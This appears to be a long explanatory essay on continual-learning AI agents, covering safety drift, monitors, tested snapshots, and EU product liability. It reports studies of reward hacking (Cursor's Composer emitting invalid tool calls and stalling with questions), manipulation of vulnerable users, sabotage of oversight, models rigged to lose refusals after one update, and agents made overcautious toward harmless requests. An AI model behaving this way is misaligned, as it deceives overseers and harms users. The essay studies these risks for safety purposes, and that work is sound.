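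An average can hide the change that matters most. Suppose 10% of a coding assistant's requests involve saving times, and it has learned to use UTC for 90% of them instead of 50%. *D* is about 0.37 on those requests, which adds 0.037 to the average. Suppose also that one request in 10,000 is for malware, and the assistant now refuses 10% of these instead of 99%. *D* is about 3.8 on those requests but adds less than 0.0004 to the average. The harmless habit therefore counts for almost 100 times as much as the lost safeguard. A developer could set a separate, tighter limit for dangerous requests, but only for the dangers it had thought of. The limit also needs a fixed reference point. If every successful retest resets the distance to zero, small changes can still add up to a change of any size, although someone will have tested the agent along the way.

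Detachable adapters, such as LoRA, restrict learning to a small set of added weights. A layer with original weights *W* uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices containing the added weights. If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. Removing *BA* restores the tested model exactly, and a lab could keep a separate adapter for each customer.

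But while the adapter is attached, it can affect every answer, including answers to requests the model should refuse. Adjusting fewer numbers can still change behaviour a lot. Adapters also struggle with larger changes in skill, although Mowshowitz thinks they can teach a model someone's preferences (*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*).

Barez also suggests dividing the model into a stable part that holds its safety behaviour and a changeable part that learns. This would be ideal, but no one knows how to do it, and in current models the same weights do both jobs. A more modest idea in the essay is to identify the internal features that produce refusals and check after every batch of updates that they still work. If there were 50 such features, checking them would take much less work than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the agent's behaviour changed. However,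 existing methods for finding features are designed for a model that doesn't change, and Barez calls tracking features as the model learns an unsolved research problem.

### Approving or undoing each change

An agent doesn't have to learn from everything it does. Subramani and colleagues describe a system that trains the agent on an output only after a separate monitor has approved it. If the monitor rejects an answer, the agent tries again. A monitor that detected the nonexistent cancellation fee, for example, could keep that conversation out of training even though the agent had kept the customer. Subramani and colleagues don't expect this to make the agent much less capable.

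The monitor has to recognise a bad lesson, which is difficult when each piece looks harmless and the harm comes only from combining them. The agent must also not learn from the monitor's scores, or it will in effect be trained to get past the monitor. To undo a bad lesson that gets through, the lab would have to store many older copies of the agent, which becomes expensive if each has a large memory.

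A person could approve the changes instead, which is realistic when each change is a few sentences of text. HunterJay's busiest agent writes about 6,000 words of notes a day, which would take 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A full-time reviewer could therefore check about 20 such agents. A small business with one agent could manage this easily, but a lab checking 10,000 would need roughly 500 reviewers.

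Nobody can read a change to several billion weights, so a reviewer would have to rely on test results or a summary of the training examples. In the scenario from Stephanie Chan's keynote, with 720,000 new versions a day, people could not review even those. A developer might compromise by keeping safety-related lessons in text, where people can approve them, and training only routine skills into the weights. Someone would still have to decide which lessons were routine, and a lesson about keeping customers happy could easily be mistaken for a routine one.

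### Repeating the training and the tests

Developers could also accept some drift and regularly correct it. Subramani and colleagues mention giving an agent a small amount of character training every day before it returns to work. Character training teaches a model consistent values and behavior.

The toy model of fading refusals gives a rough estimate of how much practice at refusing would be needed. In that model, an update that rewards refusing almost exactly cancels one that rewards complying, so the developer would need about as many practice refusals as there were updates from users that rewarded complying. Risky requests are rare, so this might not take much training. Chan's objection to the cost concerned repeating reinforcement learning on its original scale, which a small amount of daily practice might avoid. The harder problem is covering every kind of dangerous request, because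 practice at refusing malware may do little to preserve refusals of a kind that the developer left out.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to study how an agent changes as well as how it behaves at a given time. Testers would put a copy of the agent through many simulated sessions with artificial users, including hostile ones. They would use the records to train a predictive monitor, a second model that takes the agent's current state and upcoming inputs and forecasts how its behaviour will change. If the forecasts started to fail, a circuit breaker would pause learning.

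Chaos or a rare, undiscovered attractor could make these forecasts wrong, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend research on update rules that make agents more predictable. One example is a contractive rule, which shrinks the differences between two copies of an agent that receive the same inputs. If the gap shrinks by 10% per session, less than 1% of it remains after 44 sessions, so a small accident cannot grow into a large change. But the rule would also make the agent forget useful lessons, because a lesson is a difference between a copy that has learned it and one that hasn't, and that difference would shrink at the same rate. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the ideal learning agent as one that remembers a task from 200 days ago, which a fully contractive agent would not do.

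### Releasing only tested snapshots

A simpler remedy is to let the agent learn inside the lab and release only tested snapshots of it. Subramani and colleagues suggest releasing them as often as the lab can test them thoroughly, with each one replacing the last. Safety work would then come after the agent's learning again, and the test results would apply to the version in use. Cursor already tests each update to its coding model before release.

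If the lab takes a snapshot every two weeks and needs a week to test it, customers will use a version that is one to three weeks behind the learner. This delay would matter little for most jobs, especially if the agent also keeps notes about its own workplace. The notes would bring back a milder form of drift, but people could read and delete them.

Snapshots protect people only as well as the tests do, because every customer gets the same version, including any flaws the tests missed. The lab also still has to control the learner itself, which outsiders may not have tested. The protection weakens if the lab releases snapshots more often without finding a faster way to test them. HunterJay points out that if new models arrived every day or every hour, the result would be practically the same as continual learning.

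### How continual learning could improve safety

Learning after release could also make an agent safer. When a frozen model misbehaves in a situation its developer didn't foresee, the developer often adds a line to the model's standing instructions and waits for the next version. Subramani and colleagues suggest that developers could quickly retrain a learning agent to handle such cases properly, which might be more reliable than an extra instruction. They caution that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well.

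Readable memory also shows people what an agent has learned. A monitor that can already see the agent's actions and written reasoning could check its notes too. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) measures whether individual notes do harm. In one test, an agent worked through a series of database tasks, and the database's structure changed after the 20th, so earlier notes could be out of date. The researchers froze the agent's memory after task 30, then compared its performance on the last ten tasks with the whole memory and with a single note removed. They repeated this comparison five times for each note. There is no equally simple way to remove one lesson from a model's weights. Testing notes one at a time could still miss two notes that are harmful only together.

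Subramani and colleagues add that an agent with a detailed memory of its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest. But notes are only useful for safety if they are complete and stay readable. HunterJay warns that training a model to write short notes could push it towards dense text that people struggle to follow.

### How much ability the limits cost

Much of this dispute depends on how much ability an agent loses if its learning stays bounded and legible. If it loses little, labs can rely on notes and tested snapshots. If it loses a lot, Subramani and colleagues expect open-source developers to release unbounded learners anyway, and think commercial labs may feel pressure to follow.

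The most direct evidence comes from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight learning methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion weights. One test taught the model three unrelated subjects in turn: how to use software tools, how to answer financial questions, and biology. Another gave it facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and checked whether the model still knew facts that had not changed. A third asked it to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, training on one year of reports at a time. The table shows results for four of the methods. Scores for facts run from 0 to 1.

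| Method | Three subjects | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA: rewrites the model's instructions | Large gain in finance, almost all lost after biology | Highest score on new facts (0.24), but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse at predicting later years |
| SDFT: trains all weights, with a pull towards the previous version | All three at or above their starting level | Unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62% on later years |
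| GRPO: trains all weights by reinforcement learning | At least one ended below its starting level | Learned new facts without sacrificing old ones | Got worse on past and later years |
| Cartridges: trains a small add-on to a frozen model | No steady improvement | Kept old facts but learned few new ones | Steady at 55–58% |

No method did well in every setting. Harrington and colleagues conclude that text-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings, which supports Patel and Byrnes more than HunterJay. GEPA's results also show that text-based methods can forget, because new instructions can displace old ones that were still useful, although people can restore the old text.

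In the fourth test, an agent carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model raised its success rate from zero to 40%. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models differed in size and the smaller one trained on successful runs by a stronger agent. Both approaches helped at every chain length, but the agents rarely completed ten-step chains.

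The comparison is a weak test of HunterJay's prediction, which concerns models that write good notes and can store a great many of them. Harrington and colleagues used a small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they warn that larger models might give different results. GEPA also kept everything in one set of instructions, whereas an agent with a searchable library could have saved its finance instructions in one file and started another for biology.

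SDFT's results matter more for limits on drift, because its pull towards the previous version resembles a soft limit on each step, although the reference point moves after every stage. The method was good at accumulating skills and picking up slow trends, but it was bad at replacing facts that had become false and damaged the model's knowledge of facts that had not changed. A limit on drift may therefore reduce performance only a little in a job that mostly adds to what the agent knows, but much more in one where old knowledge keeps going out of date. Notes could partly compensate, since GEPA was the best of the eight methods at learning the new facts.

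Combining the two kinds of learning may reduce the loss. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan discussed evidence that a model can use its context to identify its current task, which allows more precise changes to its weights. According to the opening post of the LessWrong series, there is a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning need weight updates. It is still unclear how large those parts are. Researchers could investigate this with *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. They could give the same leading model notes in one trial and weight updates in another, and measure how much ability is lost by using notes instead of weight updates.

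## What studies and live products show about drift

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, already sells a coding agent, Composer, that it retrains on its customers' behaviour. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the retraining works and describes two ways the model learned to cheat.

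### Composer's five-hour loop

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor converts those responses into rewards. A training run then adjusts all of the model's weights to earn more reward. Cursor tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it only if it finds no significant decline.

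The speed helps the model learn because feedback is most useful when it concerns answers from the version Cursor is about to update. Feedback on an older version makes it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The gains were modest. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no figures on whether the code was secure or whether Composer still refused harmful requests.

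Composer is a true continual learner, because people's use of the product changes its weights. It is a mild case, though, since customers only use snapshots that have been tested.

The first cheat Composer learned was to write an invalid tool request when it was likely to fail at a task. Composer uses these requests, which must follow a set format, to read files and run commands. Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained an invalid request, so the failure never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

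The other cheat was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. A question is sometimes the right response to an unclear request, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, and its editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't intervened. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

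Cursor's older Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, helps to explain why holding back can pay. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

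0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does better to stay silent whenever *p* is below 25%. That was the intention. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Composer seems to have found a similar bargain where nobody wanted one, because a customer who asks for a difficult change usually wants an attempt.

Cursor reversed both habits by fixing the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken requests or how long either habit lasted. Since Composer learns from live use, some customers probably encountered both habits before the fixes.

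### Whether live users keep a model honest

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users object because they want their software to work, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

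Composer's two hacks are cases where that condition wasn't met. Users could presumably see that a broken request had left their task undone, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so users' dissatisfaction didn't affect training. Cursor credits its own monitoring, not complaints, with exposing the needless questions. Users also can't object to problems they don't notice. If Composer wrote a function with a security hole and the customer kept it, a metric based on whether users keep edits would count the function as a success.

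People even like some bad habits. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis from its users. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, so they first trained a smaller model on a million examples to predict which answers would. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was zero, 0.1 or 0.3.

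Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users. Hearts rose by 9.7% in the version that gave them less weight and by 28% in the version that gave them more. Helpfulness scores fell more with the larger weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. The model also learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often send a heart when a conversation ends.

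The researchers found the change in tone by reading answers themselves, and nobody would have reported it as a bug. They favoured the smaller weight as a compromise.

They also found that their heart predictor gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to compensate. This result supports the main assumption in the toy model of fading refusals, that users' feedback rewards an agent for giving in, and the safety score is one way to counter that effect. But the experiment is only an analogue of continual learning, because Meta trained the model on a fixed collection of past reactions and did not let it keep learning from new ones.

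An average score can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An auditor who read conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user at all. This study was another analogue, and the researchers, unlike a company, knew which users were vulnerable because they had created them.

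Some users want the bad behaviour. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter. Within a day people had it posting racist abuse. The public noticed within hours, and Microsoft apologised and shut Tay down, which was the only remedy. Tay is the usual example of a learner that its users corrupted, but some of its worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much it had learned.

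Cursor's claim therefore holds best for faults that customers can see, dislike and report in a form that feeds into the reward. Programmers give this kind of feedback when their software breaks, but people who enjoy flattery don't report it as a fault, as OpenAI found with the ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025.

Other developers can now build similar loops. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that updates a personal agent's weights during use, based on the user's corrections, repeated questions and explicit feedback. If such an agent had only one user, no other users' reactions could outweigh a bad lesson.

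### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and the habit spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. The training score for this personality was meant to reward playful language, but it also rewarded mentions of these creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, the answers with them scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

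Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. But during training, creature words also increased in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI then reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which may have strengthened the habit.

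OpenAI saw signs of the drift well before it found the cause. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked the team to check for those too. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming. Another investigation found the cause only after GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

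By then OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. The model itself still had it, and anyone could bring the goblins back by removing the instruction.

OpenAI trained each version of ChatGPT and chose when to release it, so ChatGPT was not a continual learner. Still, OpenAI took about four months to go from the first count to a repair, even though it had full access to its own rewards and data and was tracking a word that anyone can search for. A growing willingness to skip security checks would be much harder to measure.

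### When a narrow lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more serious version of the same problem. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose example answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

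In control experiments, broad misalignment did not appear after training on secure code or after training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. It also did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code, not just its content.

Two of their other findings show how retesting a learning agent with ordinary questions could miss misbehavior. Misaligned answers became more common when the question asked for a reply in a format like the training data, such as Python code. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message.

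Composer's cheating raises the question of whether learning to game a reward can spread in this way. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on automatic tests by changing the tests, skipping them or writing in the expected results. The model became more deceptive than one trained on honest answers. When they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, to hack rewards, it also sabotaged human oversight more often. Jackson and colleagues don't report finding such a spread in Composer or testing for it.

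Researchers have partly explained the effect. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some directions in the space of those numbers correspond to a kind of character the model can play. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So the model could already play a villain before fine-tuning, presumably because its original training text contained many of them, and fine-tuning made it do so.

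A developer might guard against this by blocking those directions during every update, but editing the weights afterwards left the disposition in place. The researchers also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. This is a concern for deployed agents because their bad lessons would come from many different jobs.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies of emergent misalignment rely on very small sets of questions, from fewer than ten to about fifty, and that weak answers from a damaged model can look like misaligned ones. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and applied it to eight open models and 13 training datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control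 model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so further training on a subject does not seem to cause it by itself. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a company that tracked only that rate could miss one kind of bad behaviour replacing another.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical, especially about how easily the damage can be undone. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent quick recovery largely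 disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but their result is a good reason to distrust any claim that a little corrective training will fix a drifting agent.

None of these studies involved continual learning. The researchers chose the bad data, trained once or in a few planned rounds, and knew what to look for. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe emergent misalignment and the goblins as analogues from one-off training, and argue that gradual, cumulative learning would give such failures more opportunities to appear. That is plausible, but a real agent's experience would mix good lessons with bad ones, and these experiments don't show how often the bad ones would outweigh the good.

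### Passing every test and failing after one update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that testing a model's answers cannot, on its own, guarantee anything about the model after its next update, no matter how many questions testers ask.

A model with just two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by *W*₁ and then by *W*₂. In one copy, both weights are 1, and in another, *W*₁ is 0.01 and *W*₂ is 100. Both copies return the number they receive, so nobody can tell them apart by their outputs.

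Each copy then gets one training step that lowers its answer. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other weight. With an input of 1, a step size of 0.0001 and an error slope of 1, both weights in the first copy fall to 0.9999, and its answer falls from 1 to 0.9998. In the second copy, the same step lowers *W*₁ by 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01, which brings it to zero, so the answer falls from 1 to 0.

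Bakman and colleagues do this with full layers of weights. They replace the layers *W*₁ and *W*₂ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹, for an invertible matrix *A*. The two changes cancel, so every answer stays the same, but the model responds differently to training. They prove that someone could choose *A* so that one training step on harmless data produces a particular forbidden answer. They also show, in a two-page abstract hosted by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, that a single update could release up to *h* − 1 forbidden answers at once, where *h* is the number of hidden units in the layer.

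They then built language models that behaved this way, training each one to answer safely with its current weights and unsafely after one update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, before and after a single update. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

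| Model | Before | After Alpaca update | After GSM8K update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama built to fail | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Mistral built to fail | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

The rigged models also began to give false answers to trivia questions and reveal information they had supposedly forgotten. But updating them on mathematics problems triggered little of the fault, and the method did not work when the step size was ten times smaller.

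The ordinary models mostly stayed safe. Mistral's score on AdvBench worsened by a few points, but its scores on two other sets of harmful requests changed much less. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training, and they call it an open question whether milder forms do. Their result is a warning about what testers can prove, but weak evidence about what usually happens. It is also only an analogue of learning on the job, because it comes from a single deliberate update to a sabotaged model.

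The result matters most for agents whose weights change while customers use them. A lab that tests each new version before release, as Cursor does, would find the fault then, if its tests covered it.

### Agents that learn from their own work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent's own activity changes its weights, memory, tools and workflow. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong without an attacker.

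To study changes in weights, they examined models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. All the models they tested became less safe. Two that they followed for 200 training steps declined gradually, even though the self-made problems contained nothing openly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting rate. This is close to true weight-based learning, but the model practised on its own exercises rather than on work for users.

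Memory did more damage, even though the model's weights didn't change. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With its notes, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

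Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. That is a large improvement for one instruction, but it recovered less than a third of the loss.

In another experiment, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. A company that tested this agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shao and colleagues tested leading models for the same weakness by giving them invented histories. Most, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often harmed the user or the company by doing what had scored well before. None of the models did this without the histories.

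Long notes might simply distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents with fixed weights gather experience from harmless tasks on websites, then gave them harmful ones. For comparison, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks each agent carried out, so higher is worse.

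| Model | No experience | With notes | Same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length made little difference, so the cause was the content of the notes. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where an agent had gone from safe to unsafe and found that most of the notes were ordinary instructions for completing tasks. After a hundred harmless tasks, an agent has a hundred examples of going ahead and none of stopping. Agents became less safe as they looked up more notes for each task. The researchers also tracked seven models in a simulated household, and none returned to its original level of safety on its own.

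The natural remedy is to give agents experience of refusing too. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests. The gain in safety fits the toy model of fading refusals, but that model doesn't account for the refusal of harmless requests.

These experiments compared agents before and after learning, or with and without notes. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran pairs of agents on the same tasks, only one of which could revise its own instructions, memory or tools. The agents ran on three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. They received ordinary feedback from users, and no one tried to corrupt them.

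Das and colleagues searched for safety tests that a learning agent would fail and a non-learning agent would pass. In their headline result, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the non-learning agents failed none, but that zero is partly a result of the search. Their count of every test they tried along the way is more informative. The learning agents failed 1,105 of those 3,435 tests, or 32%, and the non-learning agents failed 833, or 24%. In 242 cases only the non-learning agent failed. These figures still don't estimate how often such agents fail in ordinary use, because the tests came from a search for failures.

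Learning did make the agents more useful. On the 720 selected tests, they completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their partners. Reusable tools caused the most failures. For instance, one agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked, and that default carried over to later tasks.

Das and colleagues also tried to catch the failures by monitoring Kimi's written reasoning. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from revised instructions or memory but only 55% of those from tools, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it then runs is faulty.

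The experiments in which agents write and reuse their own notes involve true continual learning, unlike the fine-tuning studies, although they take place in simulated workplaces. They are also the strongest evidence that drift can happen without bad data or bad intentions. Deleting the notes would undo the damage, but it would also erase everything useful the agent had learned. Milder remedies have recovered only part of the lost safety.

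There is little evidence yet about agents that edit their own weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, some graded mathematics problems and a programming workspace. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Two smaller models broke themselves with random changes. Each session started from the original weights, so improvements did not build up as they would in a continual learner. The researchers did not measure how the edits affected safety.

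### What safety researchers expect

Researchers' forecasts vary widely because there is so little direct evidence about weight-based learners. Ten people answered the 2026 survey that accompanied the LessWrong series on continual learning, and one asked the organisers not to publish any of their answers. Respondents could skip questions, so some results come from only six or seven people.

Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. The survey defined a transformative system as one able to do the work of most full-time jobs, or of jobs that pay over half the world's wages. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points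 apart, so averaging them would be pointless. The people who agreed to take part may also not be typical of the field.

The respondents' comments are more useful than their forecasts. One gave a 40% chance of widespread agents within three years, but would have given 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another thought labs had not introduced continual learning because they cannot know what users will write, and so cannot control how the model will behave. A third suspected continual learning was closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside the labs might already be sharing much of what they learn through common code and files of saved skills.

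## Who pays when a learning agent causes harm

Most of the drift researchers have observed would cause ordinary losses, such as an undeserved refund or a leaked private detail. Liability law determines who pays for these losses. If labs expect to pay, they have a reason to hold a learning agent back, as the second LessWrong commenter hoped.

### Ordinary claims need no catastrophe

Suppose a learning agent keeps the accounts for a chain of garden centres. Its users often praise it for tidying up, and after several months it deletes four years of supplier records it has wrongly classed as duplicates. Nobody is hurt, but the chain spends $50,000 rebuilding them.

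The chain might sue the lab for breach of contract if the lab had promised to keep the records safe. How much the chain could recover would depend on the wording of the contract, which the lab probably wrote.

The chain might also sue the lab for negligence, which is carelessness that causes foreseeable harm. It would have to show that a reasonable lab would have taken more care, for example by retesting the agent after each update or making it ask before deleting anything.

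Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. This matters for learning agents because a lab could follow the best known methods and still release one that drifts.

If the agent learned staff salaries from the chain's payroll and revealed them to a different customer, the staff might also have a claim under privacy law, even if they had lost no money.

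Courts have long handled claims like these. The new difficulty is that the agent had changed between its release by the lab and the deletion of the records, and the chain's own staff had helped change it.

### When three parties shape one model

Wilf-Townsend illustrates this difficulty with an example from insurance. A lab builds a general model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. A salesperson at an insurance agency then uses the tool every day, and it eventually learns from that use to discriminate illegally against clients, without the salesperson intending it.

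All three have an excuse. The lab's model did not discriminate when the lab released it. The software company only added features that its industry wanted. The salesperson caused the change but is much less able than the lab to understand the risk or guard against it.

Wilf-Townsend does not say who is at fault in the example, but uses it to support a broader argument about expertise and control. Today the labs have both, so they are the obvious parties to hold responsible. Continual learning would give some of the control to users, who mostly lack the expertise, which might make it harder to hold developers liable for what their models become.

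But a lab chooses how much control to give up. It designs the update rule, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can limit drift, retest the model or switch learning off. Wilf-Townsend points out that a lot depends on where the model runs, because a lab could do much less about a copy on a customer's computer. Monitoring every customer's copy would also raise privacy concerns.

The clients in the example could sue without solving this puzzle, and would normally start with the agency that overcharged them or turned them away. The agency could try to recover the money from the software company, and the software company from the lab. The contracts between them would largely decide who ended up paying. If the agency was small, it might run out of money first. Wilf-Townsend raises the same problem with users who deliberately train a model to break the law. There is a strong argument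 for making them pay, but they may be hard to find or too poor to pay.

The example also assumes that the tool learns separately for each user. If the lab pools lessons from all its users, a client in Ohio could be harmed by something the model learned from a salesperson in Texas. The Ohio agency did nothing to cause the change, so the lab would find it much harder to blame the user.

### What the EU's new directive covers

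European law is about to settle several of these questions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026 (the EU corrected the date by a day in May). It imposes strict liability and counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, add that software includes AI systems that people use over the internet.

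Suppose a family pays for a learning agent to organise their files. The agent learns that the family likes having free storage space, and later deletes ten years of photographs that have no backup.

The family must first show that the agent was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The court must consider "any ability to continue to learn" after the product goes on the market. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A lab therefore can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could predict what the agent would learn. It also can't make an unsafe agent acceptable by listing everything that might go wrong.

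Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product's release. The directive removes this defence when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The recitals explicitly mention machine-learning algorithms in this context. An agent that runs on the lab's servers would stay within the lab's control for its whole life, so the lab couldn't use this defence even if the agent didn't delete photographs on the day of its release.

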